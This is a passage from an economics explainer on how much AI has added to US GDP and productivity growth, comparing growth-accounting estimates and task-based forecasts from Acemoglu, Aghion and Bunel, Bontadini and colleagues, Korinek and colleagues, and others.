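| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Less labour in data centres | −0.4 |
| Less electricity | −11.9 |
| Less labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Several of these entries rest on rough assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of computing goes to training and half to answering requests, and that revenue is 1.5 times the cost of computing for answering requests. Their resulting revenue estimate is more than twice the $72 billion that Bontadini and colleagues estimate for worldwide sales of AI software and services in 2025. Part of the difference may come from free services, which use computing but bring in no sales.

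The $251 billion also can't be read as AI's share of ordinary GDP. An insurer's API bill counts as a final sale in the island's accounts, but in the ordinary accounts it is a cost of producing insurance.

Adjusting for quality raises AI GDP growth in 2025 from 145 per cent to more than 2,600 per cent. In 2023 prices, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the American economy. People bought that much AI only because its price had collapsed, and they used much of it for tasks that would not have been worth paying for at 2023 prices.

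The quality adjustment also relies on benchmark scores. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between the scores and economic value is uncertain, and add that people may use more powerful models than simple tasks need. They calculate, as an upper bound, that American GDP growth would have been 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final output.

Their figures are more useful for measuring how much AI the country could produce than how much it gained from AI. They argue that this capacity is worth tracking because AI may come to replace human labour rather than assist it. The number of people able to use AI would then no longer limit its effect on output.

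### Why imported chips add so little to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from spending. If a company spends $4 billion on American construction and $10 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $14 billion, imports rise by $10 billion and GDP rises by $4 billion. The subtraction removes the foreign production counted in investment, and does not mean that imports make the economy smaller.

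Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) make this calculation for software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment in a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Axios' *AI's hidden boost* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, which readers can use to calculate the contribution before imports in early 2026.

| Contribution to annualised US GDP growth, percentage points | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
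|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| **Net contribution** | **0.14** | **0.73** |

Imports offset about four-fifths of the contribution in the first of these quarters and less than two-fifths in the next, so a single quarter is a poor guide. The figures also include ordinary office software and computers, because the accounts do not separate them from AI. An analyst could instead extend the pre-2023 trend and attribute anything above it to AI, but this method becomes less reliable as other causes of change build up.

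AI-related products made up 23 per cent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023, according to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited by Axios. ING (2026) put technology imports at $60 billion a month in August 2026, three times the level of two years earlier. Higher chip prices account for part of that increase.

Imports reduce the investment boom's contribution to GDP but not its contribution to capital. Suppose a country imports chips worth 1 per cent of its GDP, with an annual user cost of 50 cents per dollar of chips. The chips add nothing to GDP when they arrive. Once installed, they add capital services worth 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. If the data centres have no customers yet, measured TFP is 0.5 per cent lower than it would have been. If the chips earn exactly their user cost, TFP is unchanged and all the extra output counts as capital deepening.

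## Has AI raised productivity growth so far?

American productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but the official statistics cannot show how much of the pickup came from AI, because they have no separate category for it. Economists' indirect estimates of AI's contribution range from very little to about half of recent growth in output per hour, mainly because economists count different things as AI.

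### The American record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares productivity growth across whole business cycles, so that booms and slumps roughly cancel. The latest cycle is unfinished.

| Private business outside farming, growth in per cent a year | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital per hour | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
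| Output per hour | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than it did from 2007 to 2019, and faster TFP growth accounts for more than half of the difference. But the earlier period is a low baseline because it includes the financial crisis and a slow recovery. TFP growth since 2019 has been only slightly above its post-1987 average of 0.9 per cent a year, and below its 2000–07 rate.

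TFP growth also fell by almost half in 2025, while AI use was spreading. A single year of growth, whether strong as in 2024 or weak as in 2025, is too little evidence to tell whether AI has a large effect or none.

Quarterly figures for output per hour are more recent but volatile. Annualised growth was 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The agency later revised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The 3.6 per cent growth in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a trend by itself. Over the full year to that quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, almost exactly its average rate since late 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity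 up 2.1 percent*).

TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's account of a Bureau of Labor Statistics report of 20 November 2026. If AI were raising productivity wherever people use it, TFP should be rising in many industries. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reported gains in 13 of 21 industries in 2024.

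Aggregate TFP can grow even when TFP falls in most industries, because a few large industries can outweigh the rest. In 2024, TFP grew by 6.0 per cent in retail trade, a large industry, and by 0.8 per cent in information, but fell by 0.8 per cent in finance. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025), which the agency has since revised.

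TFP in wholesale trade fell by 1.2 per cent in 2024, but the industry rose to the top of the list in 2025. Its output per hour grew by 4.4 per cent that year, because output rose by 3.1 per cent while hours fell by 1.2 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026)). Such a large turnaround in one year is more typical of changes in demand or measurement than of a technology that spreads gradually, though AI may have helped wholesalers manage with fewer staff.

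### The case for a large effect

Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI is already visible in these statistics. They reason that AI reaches businesses mainly as software, so they calculate the production and use effects of software for the US nonfarm economy.

| 2017–24 | Share of value added | Growth, per cent a year | Contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP in software-producing industries (production effect) | 6.3% | 5.6 | 0.37 |
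| Software capital per hour (use effect) | 6.9% | Nearly 10 | 0.67 |
| **Total** | | | **1.04** |

Multiplying the rounded averages in the first row gives 0.35, not 0.37. The draft's text gives 0.37 as the figure for 2012–17, but that figure fits the totals only for 2017–24.

Output per hour grew by 2.0 per cent a year in this period, so software accounts for about half of the growth. In 2012–17, output per hour grew by 0.8 per cent a year and software contributed 0.4 points. Software also accounts for about half of the acceleration between the two periods, 0.6 of the 1.2 points.

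Much of the use effect comes from software R&D, which the American accounts keep separate from software and which includes much of the cost of training AI models. Bontadini and colleagues move this spending into their measure of software in four steps:

1. They take companies' answers to an official survey that asks how much of their R&D concerns software. This includes software embedded in other products, such as the guidance system of a vehicle.
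2. They adjust the answers to match the national accounts. For 2022 this gives $303 billion of software R&D, out of $678 billion of business R&D.
3. They build a capital stock from the yearly spending and calculate its user cost, following the methods of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.
4. They add the contribution of this stock to that of ordinary software. The two contributions are nearly equal, at about a third of a point each.

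The official figures already count software R&D as capital, so reclassifying it changes only the share of growth attributed to software, not total growth. If software R&D were excluded, software's contribution in 2017–24 would be about 0.7 percentage points a year, or a third of growth in output per hour instead of half.

The survey has included the question in its present form only since 2013. Estimates for earlier years combine different surveys, which makes the stock of software R&D at the start of the comparison less certain, and therefore also its growth in 2012–17.

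### How much of the software is AI?

The calculation includes all software, from language models to payroll systems. The software-producing industries also include newspaper publishers, because the official data group them with software publishers. Most of the period from 2017 to 2024 came before generative AI was in wide use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so only the last two of the seven years of growth came after it.

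The estimate shrinks as the definition of AI gets narrower:

| What counts as AI | Contribution in 2017–24, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| All software, including software R&D | 1.0 |
| All software, excluding software R&D | 0.7 |
| Only the increase in software's contribution since 2012–17 | 0.6 |
| Only the part of that increase in 2023 and 2024 | About 0.2 |

The last row shows the share of the increase that came after ChatGPT's release, which is two-sevenths if the increase was the same in every year. Even this figure includes the effect of every improvement in software in those two years, not only those due to AI.

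An estimate based on AI research spending is smaller. In 2022 American companies spent $33 billion of their own money on AI R&D and about eight times as much on software R&D. If AI's share of the contribution matched its share of the spending, AI R&D would have added about 0.04 percentage points a year. This estimate is probably too low because AI research was likely growing faster than other software research. It also excludes any gains to the firms that use the resulting models.

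Bontadini and colleagues could reply that AI predates ChatGPT. They date the deep-learning revolution to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They choose 2017 as their dividing line because Google researchers published the transformer design behind today's language models that year. Large technology firms were using machine learning to forecast demand well before 2022. If AI includes these earlier systems, some of software's contribution in 2012–17 also came from AI, and subtracting that whole contribution removes too much.

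The draft says that more research would be needed to establish whether AI caused the acceleration, and that its conclusion holds if one treats software as a reflection of AI. The abstract of the published version omits this condition and describes AI as "already materially affecting" official productivity measures (Bontadini and colleagues).

A change in price measurement may also explain part of the acceleration. TFP growth in the software-producing industries, which include cloud providers, rose from 2.5 per cent a year in 2012–17 to 5.6 per cent in 2017–24. The Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud services that begins in 2016, so it covers all of the later period but only the end of the earlier one. If the new index falls faster than the old one, it raises cloud providers' measured TFP growth and lowers that of their customers. The production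 effect would then grow without any change in aggregate productivity.

Other features of the method lead it to understate AI's contribution. Bontadini and colleagues leave out AI chips and robots, and their use effect misses businesses that pay for AI per request, because those payments do not count as capital.

### The comparison with Europe

Bontadini and colleagues made a similar calculation for the United Kingdom and a group of ten European Union countries, using data through 2019.

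| Contribution of software in 2015–19, percentage points a year | Production effect | Use effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Ten EU countries | 0.04 | About 0.15 | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 0.14 | About 0.15 | 0.28 |

The real gap is probably wider, because the European figures include software R&D and the American ones do not. Europe's software industries fell behind mainly because their TFP grew more slowly and European firms added software capital more slowly. Relative to the economy, these industries were not much smaller than America's.

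The American lead in software was already large before generative AI. Productivity has since grown faster in the United States than in Europe, but this could be a continuation of that lead and does not by itself show that American firms have gained more from AI.

### Two less optimistic assessments

By contrast, Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on aggregate productivity "appear to be small so far" and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms either do not use AI or do not use it intensively. They do, however, expect large and lasting effects in the future. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026.

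In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard University, studied how data-centre construction has affected demand. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate the rise in data-centre spending above its 2015–22 trend. The extra spending reached 1.3 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, and Furman assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports. It raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent in the simulation, or 0.6 per cent when the simulation included the accompanying rise in share prices.

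The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI or from the new data centres themselves. Furman believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The three assessments conflict less than they seem to:

| | What counts as AI | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | All software and software R&D | 2017–24 | Contribution to growth in output per hour | 1.0 points a year |
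| Carollo and colleagues | Mainly generative AI | To mid-2026 | Effect on aggregate productivity | Small |
| Furman | Extra data-centre spending and higher share prices | Mid-2024 to late 2026 | Effect of demand on the level of GDP | 0.6 per cent |

All three results could be correct. Software could account for half of growth since 2017 even if generative AI has contributed little so far. A boom in data-centre construction could raise GDP whether or not anyone uses the centres productively.

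Two questions of fact remain open whichever definitions are used. One is why TFP in the software industries accelerated after 2017, particularly whether machine learning caused it. The other is how much using generative AI has added to business output since 2023.

Researchers have little direct evidence on whether AI has raised productivity growth so far. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* looks for signs of AI's effects in industry data. In its main model, AI raises productivity and saves inputs. This result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread, which is hard to date precisely.

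Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives said that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The executives may be too optimistic, or the statistics may miss some of the benefit, because the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, and price indexes often miss improvements in products.

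### Other explanations for the pickup

The pandemic changed which businesses survived and how they worked. Americans also started many more businesses after 2020 than before. Both changes could have moved workers to more productive firms, which raises aggregate TFP even if no firm improves.

The pandemic complicates the software estimates too, because it raised them in two ways that did not require better AI. Shops and offices bought software in 2020 and 2021 because customers and staff were at home, which raised the use effect. Software companies could serve many of the extra customers with little extra labour or equipment, which raised their measured TFP.

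Strong demand can also raise measured productivity for a time. In Furman's simulation, GDP is 0.6 per cent higher and the unemployment rate is about 0.3 percentage points lower. If employment is about 0.3 per cent higher as a result, output per worker is also about 0.3 per cent higher, which adds roughly 0.15 percentage points a year to its growth over two years. Some of that gain would come from longer hours, and some from people working harder and machines being used more. So the AI boom may have raised measured productivity slightly through construction and share prices alone.

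Fernald's utilisation adjustment should remove some of these gains from TFP growth, but it would miss extra effort or machine use that comes without longer hours.

During the boom in AI investment, private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, according to Furman. If data centres drew money away from factories and offices, the contribution that growth accounting attributes to AI capital would overstate the net gain to the economy.

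Undercounting hours worked could also exaggerate productivity growth. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* estimates that trend growth in American productivity has risen from less than 2.0 per cent a year in 2009–19 to 2.5 per cent, but describes a possible bias. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but leave them out of their unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The agency adjusts its survey once a year to match those records, so measured hours would leave out some of these workers' labour while output would include what they produce.

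If this error lowered measured growth in hours by 0.2 points a year, it would raise measured growth in output per hour by 0.2 points and TFP growth by about 0.13 points, since labour has a weight of about 0.63. The agency used the latest of these yearly corrections when it revised its productivity figures in March 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026)). The size of any bias is unknown, but it may have grown in 2024 and 2025, the years economists are examining for an effect of AI.

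### Rapid gains in the information sector

Productivity has risen fastest in industries closely tied to developing and running AI. In the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) suggests this may be an early effect of AI.

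Output per worker in the information sector had already been growing by an average of 7.7 per cent a year since 2010, so only the extra 6 points are new. The sector employs 1.8 per cent of workers but produces a larger share of output. If that share were 6 per cent, the extra growth would have added about 0.4 points to economy-wide productivity growth. Economy-wide output per worker grew about 1 point faster than its average of 1.2 per cent a year since 2010, so on that assumption the information sector would account for about two-fifths of the acceleration.

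Output per worker is also a poor guide to TFP in a sector that is investing heavily in chips. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' original figures for 2024, the information industry's output grew by 4.1 per cent while its labour input fell by 0.9 per cent, so output per unit of labour rose by about 5 per cent. But capital input grew by 6.5 per cent and purchased inputs by 2.8 per cent, which left TFP growth of only 0.8 per cent. The 13.7 per cent rise in 2026 could likewise come largely from capital deepening. AI would still have contributed, but through a use effect rather than higher TFP.

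### Could the data tell a J-curve from no effect?

Weak TFP growth might mean that AI has had little effect so far, or that firms are in the dip of the productivity J-curve, building know-how that the accounts do not record.

Suppose unrecorded investment in using AI, such as training and redesigning work, is 0.5 per cent of output. It grows by 60 per cent a year, and the stock of know-how by 30 per cent. With measured TFP growth of 0.8 per cent, the error formula for missing intangibles gives

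measured − true = 0.005 × [0.8 − (60 − 30)] = −0.15 percentage points

True TFP growth would then be about 0.95 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if there were no hidden investment. The official figure would be the same in both cases. The difference of about 0.15 percentage points is half the size of the revisions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics made to its estimate for 2024.

Ordinary fluctuations in TFP growth make even larger effects hard to detect. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, half the figure that Basu and colleagues found for 1949–96. If growth in each year is independent of growth in other years, the difference between average growth in 2007–19 and in 2019–25 has a standard error of 0.5 points. The observed rise of 0.4 points is smaller than this, so it could be due to chance. Even an economist who knew the old trend exactly would need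 16 years of data to detect a lasting increase of 0.5 points at two standard errors, and 100 years to detect an increase of 0.2 points.

Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to produce less of a J-curve than steam or electricity did, because firms can often get it by updating software they already have on computers they already own. If they are right, there is little unmeasured investment to correct for, so small measured gains from generative AI mean the true gains are small too.

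But firms can get access to AI quickly without reorganising their business around it. The executives' reports of shallow use suggest that many firms have neither gained much from AI nor spent much on redesigning their work. If so, most of the J-curve's dip is yet to come, and measured TFP could weaken as firms start to use AI seriously.

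## Why do forecasts of AI's contribution differ?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth in output per hour over a decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, according to a review cited by Bontadini and colleagues. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the highest from the consultancy McKinsey. Most forecasters use the same method but disagree about its inputs.

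The method is task accounting, which treats the economy's work as a long list of tasks, such as checking an invoice or answering a complaint. The forecaster estimates four things:

1. the share of tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, weighted by their cost (the "exposed" tasks)
2. the share of exposed tasks on which AI will be worth using
3. the cost saved on each of those tasks
4. the number of years that adoption will take

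Multiplying the first three gives the total gain in TFP, and dividing that by the fourth gives the gain per year. Bontadini and colleagues illustrate this with rough figures of 30 per cent, 20 per cent, 30 per cent and ten years, taken from work at the OECD. Of every $100 the economy spends on production, $30 goes on exposed tasks, and $6 of that goes on tasks for which firms will use AI. Saving 30 per cent of that $6 cuts costs by $1.80. TFP is then about 1.8 per cent higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.18 percentage points a year. Weighting tasks by cost rests on Hulten's theorem, applied to tasks instead of industries.

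The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) forecasts a higher contribution for the United States, of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. Faster adoption alone could produce a figure in that range. If firms used AI on 40 per cent of exposed tasks instead of 20, or reached 20 per cent in five years instead of ten, the rough calculation would give 0.36 points a year.

A later brief by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) covers the G7 countries and varies the speed of adoption across three scenarios. The underlying paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, projects the largest gains in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, which specialise in finance and IT services. The gains are up to 50 per cent smaller in several other G7 countries, partly because the paper assumes slower adoption there.

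### One formula, two answers

Two forecasts published in 2024 used the same formula but differed by a factor of about ten. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* put the gain in TFP at about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* put it at about 0.7 percentage points a year. Both calculate the overall cost saving by multiplying the proportion of labour cost that AI saves by labour's share of total cost, because saving labour does not reduce other costs, such as office rent.

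The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's total of 0.66 per cent changes as Aghion and Bunel's inputs replace his one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | TFP gain over ten years after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
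| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

None of the three big differences looks extreme, but they all push the estimate in the same direction, and multiplying them together produces a large gap. Aghion and Bunel got 0.07 points a year when they combined the lowest values they considered plausible, and 1.24 when they combined the highest.

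### The inputs two years later

Acemoglu's figure for exposure comes from a study that rated each task by whether AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. The OECD's economists used ratings from the same research but averaged them across sectors, and got 35 per cent. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 per cent from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study gives a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and they assumed that the two were similar.

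*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses data from late 2025 on what people use AI for, and estimates that AI affects 14 per cent of American work. Its source counts the working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of the AI model Claude, with half weight when Claude only assists. The paper comes from The Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic makes Claude. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out other companies' models and gives no weight to tasks with little use.

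If AI already affects 14 per cent of work, Acemoglu's estimate of 20 per cent looks too low for a ten-year forecast. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 60 per cent would require AI to affect nearly all office, professional, managerial and sales jobs, which 62 per cent of American workers hold, or to spread to manual jobs.

Both forecasts took the share of tasks worth automating from the same study, which covered only computer vision. It found that, at the costs of the time, AI would pay for itself in 23 per cent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing would get 22 per cent cheaper each year, which raises the share to about 50 per cent in ten years. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen by more than 90 per cent a year, which favours the higher figure.

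But firms and workers don't necessarily use AI just because models are cheap. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 they used it for only about 10 per cent of the occasions on which they performed an affected task. This estimate is a judgement based on surveys of firms, because nobody counts the occasions. Multiplying it by the 14 per cent gives 1.4 per cent of all work. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6 per cent after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 per cent.

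The newer evidence on savings falls between the two forecasts. Acemoglu averaged a 14 per cent productivity gain for customer service staff and a 40 per cent gain for analysts. Aghion and Bunel used 25 per cent for customer service, because the gain grew as staff got used to the tool, and added a study of programmers that found 56 per cent. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35 to 57 per cent in output per hour, based on field trials and leading firms, which is equivalent to saving 26 to 36 per cent of the labour cost. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude puts output per hour at about five times the level without it, but people choose which tasks to bring to it.

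Aghion and Bunel's 40 per cent may also be too high because they treat a 40 per cent gain in productivity as a 40 per cent saving in cost. If a worker produces 40 per cent more in an hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by only 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4). Correcting for this lowers their forecast from 0.68 to 0.49 percentage points a year.

Putting the mid-2026 figures into the formula, with labour's share at 60 per cent, gives

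0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = 0.25 to 0.38 per cent

where the last term is the gain in logarithms. On this reckoning AI has already delivered between two-fifths and three-fifths of the TFP gain that Acemoglu forecast for the decade, and about a twentieth of Aghion and Bunel's. It is a calculation from the same formula rather than a measurement, and a gain that small would not show up in the official figures. Still, it suggests that Acemoglu's total will prove too low unless adoption almost stops. Aghion and Bunel's total needs a large acceleration, which is possible: in Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, TFP in 2030 is 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI.

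### A forecast from growth accounting

Bontadini and colleagues do not add up tasks. They forecast that AI could raise growth in output per hour by as much as 1 percentage point a year in the United States and 0.3 points in Europe. They use Oulton's formula, with the production of intangibles in place of the production of computers. They also assume that intangibles have the same share of output as of income:

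boost to growth = (share ÷ labour's share + share) × TFP lead

The TFP lead is how much faster, thanks to AI, TFP grows in making intangibles than in the rest of the economy. With labour's share at 60 per cent, the formula gives these results in percentage points a year:

| Share of intangibles | Lead of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2.5 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
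| 10% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The American forecast uses a share of 15 per cent and a lead of 2.5 points, while the European one uses a share of 10 per cent and a lead of 1 point. The lead accounts for most of the gap, since the European forecast would rise from 0.27 to 0.67 points with the American lead but only to 0.40 with the American share.

The 2.5 figure comes from TFP growth in the American software industries, which exceeded growth in business as a whole by 2.1 points a year in 2012–17 and by 4.7 points a year in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point increase in this gap to generative AI, although most of the second period came before firms were using it.

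They then apply a lead measured in software to every kind of intangible, including brands and organisation. If the gains were limited to the software industries, which produce 6.3 per cent of output, the American forecast would be about 0.4 points instead of 1.

As a check, they point out that the prices of all intangibles fell by 2.5 per cent a year relative to other prices in 2019–22. That supports a total lead of 2.5 points, some of which may have existed before AI, whereas the software figure of 2.6 is an increase in the lead. Their similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The European figure of 1 point is rough, and is based on a judgement that the lead there has been smaller.

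The two methods also differ in how long the gains last. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI. In Bontadini and colleagues' model, the extra growth continues as long as intangibles keep their lead, but the model does not specify when that growth would reach its full rate.

### Converting TFP into output per hour

Acemoglu's forecast circulates both as 0.07 points a year and as 0.12. The first is growth in TFP and the second is growth in output per hour. Task accounting produces a TFP figure directly. To get to output per hour, a forecaster has to add the investment that higher TFP makes worthwhile. If capital eventually grows in step with output, then

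growth of output per hour = TFP growth + capital's share × growth of output per hour

which rearranges to TFP growth divided by labour's share. With a labour share of 60 per cent, 0.07 becomes 0.12. The OECD publishes its forecast both ways, as 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity, which implies a labour share of about 65 per cent.

| Percentage points a year | TFP | Output per hour |
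|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, United States | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, Europe | 0.10 | 0.3 |

Bontadini and colleagues count only the production effect as TFP, which for the United States is 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.38 points. The rest of their 1-point forecast for output per hour is capital deepening, which is larger than the simple conversion implies because intangible capital grows faster than output. Their US forecast for output per hour is therefore close to Aghion and Bunel's, but their TFP forecast is only a little over half as large. Comparing their 1 point with Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, which is a TFP figure, would wrongly suggest that Bontadini and colleagues forecast the larger TFP gain.

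Aghion and Bunel made a second forecast, based on history. Growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom of 1996–2007. They suggest that AI could have a similar effect. This range should be compared with their figure of 1.1, not 0.68, so their two forecasts are closer than they first appear.

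Dividing the TFP gain by labour's share understates output growth when AI replaces workers instead of helping them. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, TFP is 3.1 per cent higher in 2030. Dividing by labour's share would give about 5 per cent more output, but their model gives 8.3 per cent. Three-quarters of the work that AI does in this scenario passes from people to capital, so firms need more computers and data centres. The capital stock grows by 13.8 per cent, which with a weight of about 0.4 accounts for the output growth beyond the TFP gain. The result depends on how easily the economy can supply that capital. Output rises by 6.4 per cent if capital is scarce, and by 10 per cent if investors will supply any amount at the usual return.

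### When the weights move

Task accounting gives each task a fixed weight, its share of cost before AI. This method works when the savings are small. Suppose an insurer spends $100 on each claim, $20 on reading documents and $80 on inspections and negotiation. AI cuts the cost of reading by 90 per cent, so a claim now costs $82, and reading is only 2.4 per cent of that. If a better model cuts the cost of reading by another 90 per cent, the insurer saves $1.80, or about 2 per cent. A forecaster who still gave reading a weight of 20 per cent would expect the insurer to save 18 per cent.

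David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi study such effects in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). These second-order effects grow with the square of the improvement, so they hardly matter unless the saving is large. They can make the fixed-weight forecast too high or too low. If the insurer could do fewer inspections by reading more documents, the weight of reading would fall by less or even rise, and the forecast could be too low. Supply bottlenecks and barriers that keep workers from moving between industries also change the result.

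These corrections look modest for existing forecasts. Bontadini and colleagues report that the OECD's economists added Baqaee and Farhi's terms to their own forecast and found them small in most cases. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, the simple product gives a TFP gain of 3.2 per cent and the exact calculation gives 2.9 per cent. In their extreme scenario, the figures are 14.4 and 13.4 per cent. Changes in the weights therefore cannot explain a tenfold gap between forecasts.

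### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even if AI read documents for free, the insurer would still spend $80 on each claim. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that whole economies work the same way. They call the tasks that remain with people "weak links", because total output depends on those tasks however fast machines get at everything else.

One historical study estimates that machines have improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. It also finds that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost all of the TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had improved just as fast. Most of the benefit came from automating new tasks, and much less from improving machines at tasks they already did.

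In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years. Output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. These figures exclude any contribution AI makes to keeping growth at its past pace, as tractors and computers did, so they are not directly comparable with Acemoglu's or with Aghion and Bunel's. They are also very preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks each industry had automated, and they warn that the results could change when they improve these estimates.

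Weak links are a bigger problem for Bontadini and colleagues' forecast than for the task forecasts, which already exclude most work that AI cannot do. Oulton's formula assumes that firms keep spending the same share of their income on a technology as it gets cheaper. But the insurer's spending on reading fell from a fifth of its costs to a fortieth. If intangibles followed the same pattern, their share would shrink, and so would the boost to growth. The estimates in Bontadini and colleagues' later draft, from April 2026, fit an economy with weak links and too little investment in reorganising firms.

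*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Better information about AI's abilities may therefore not settle their disagreement.

### New tasks and faster research

Both methods leave out tasks that do not exist yet. If AI leads to new products and services that people want, the forecasts are too low. But a new task can also be an extra step in making the same product, such as checking an AI's work before it reaches a customer. Jones and Tonetti point out that when every task is essential, adding one can reduce output. A forecast that leaves out this checking would be too high.

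In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks also return work to people. The TFP gain is almost unchanged, but firms need less new capital, so output rises by less.

Leaving out faster research makes the forecasts too low. Aghion and Bunel call their estimate a lower bound in this respect, because automating the production of ideas could raise growth permanently rather than for a decade. But growth could also fall short of their estimate, because a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out new firms, as Aghion and Bunel think large companies did after the computer boom. Bontadini and colleagues include cheaper commercial R&D, but not the possibility that AI changes how science works, or the benefits that other firms get from copying.

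The effect of faster research may take a long time to appear. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a research budget about a third larger raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. If the budget stayed that much larger, the stock would eventually be about 10 per cent higher, but this would take decades. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 4 per cent by 2040 also includes automated research.

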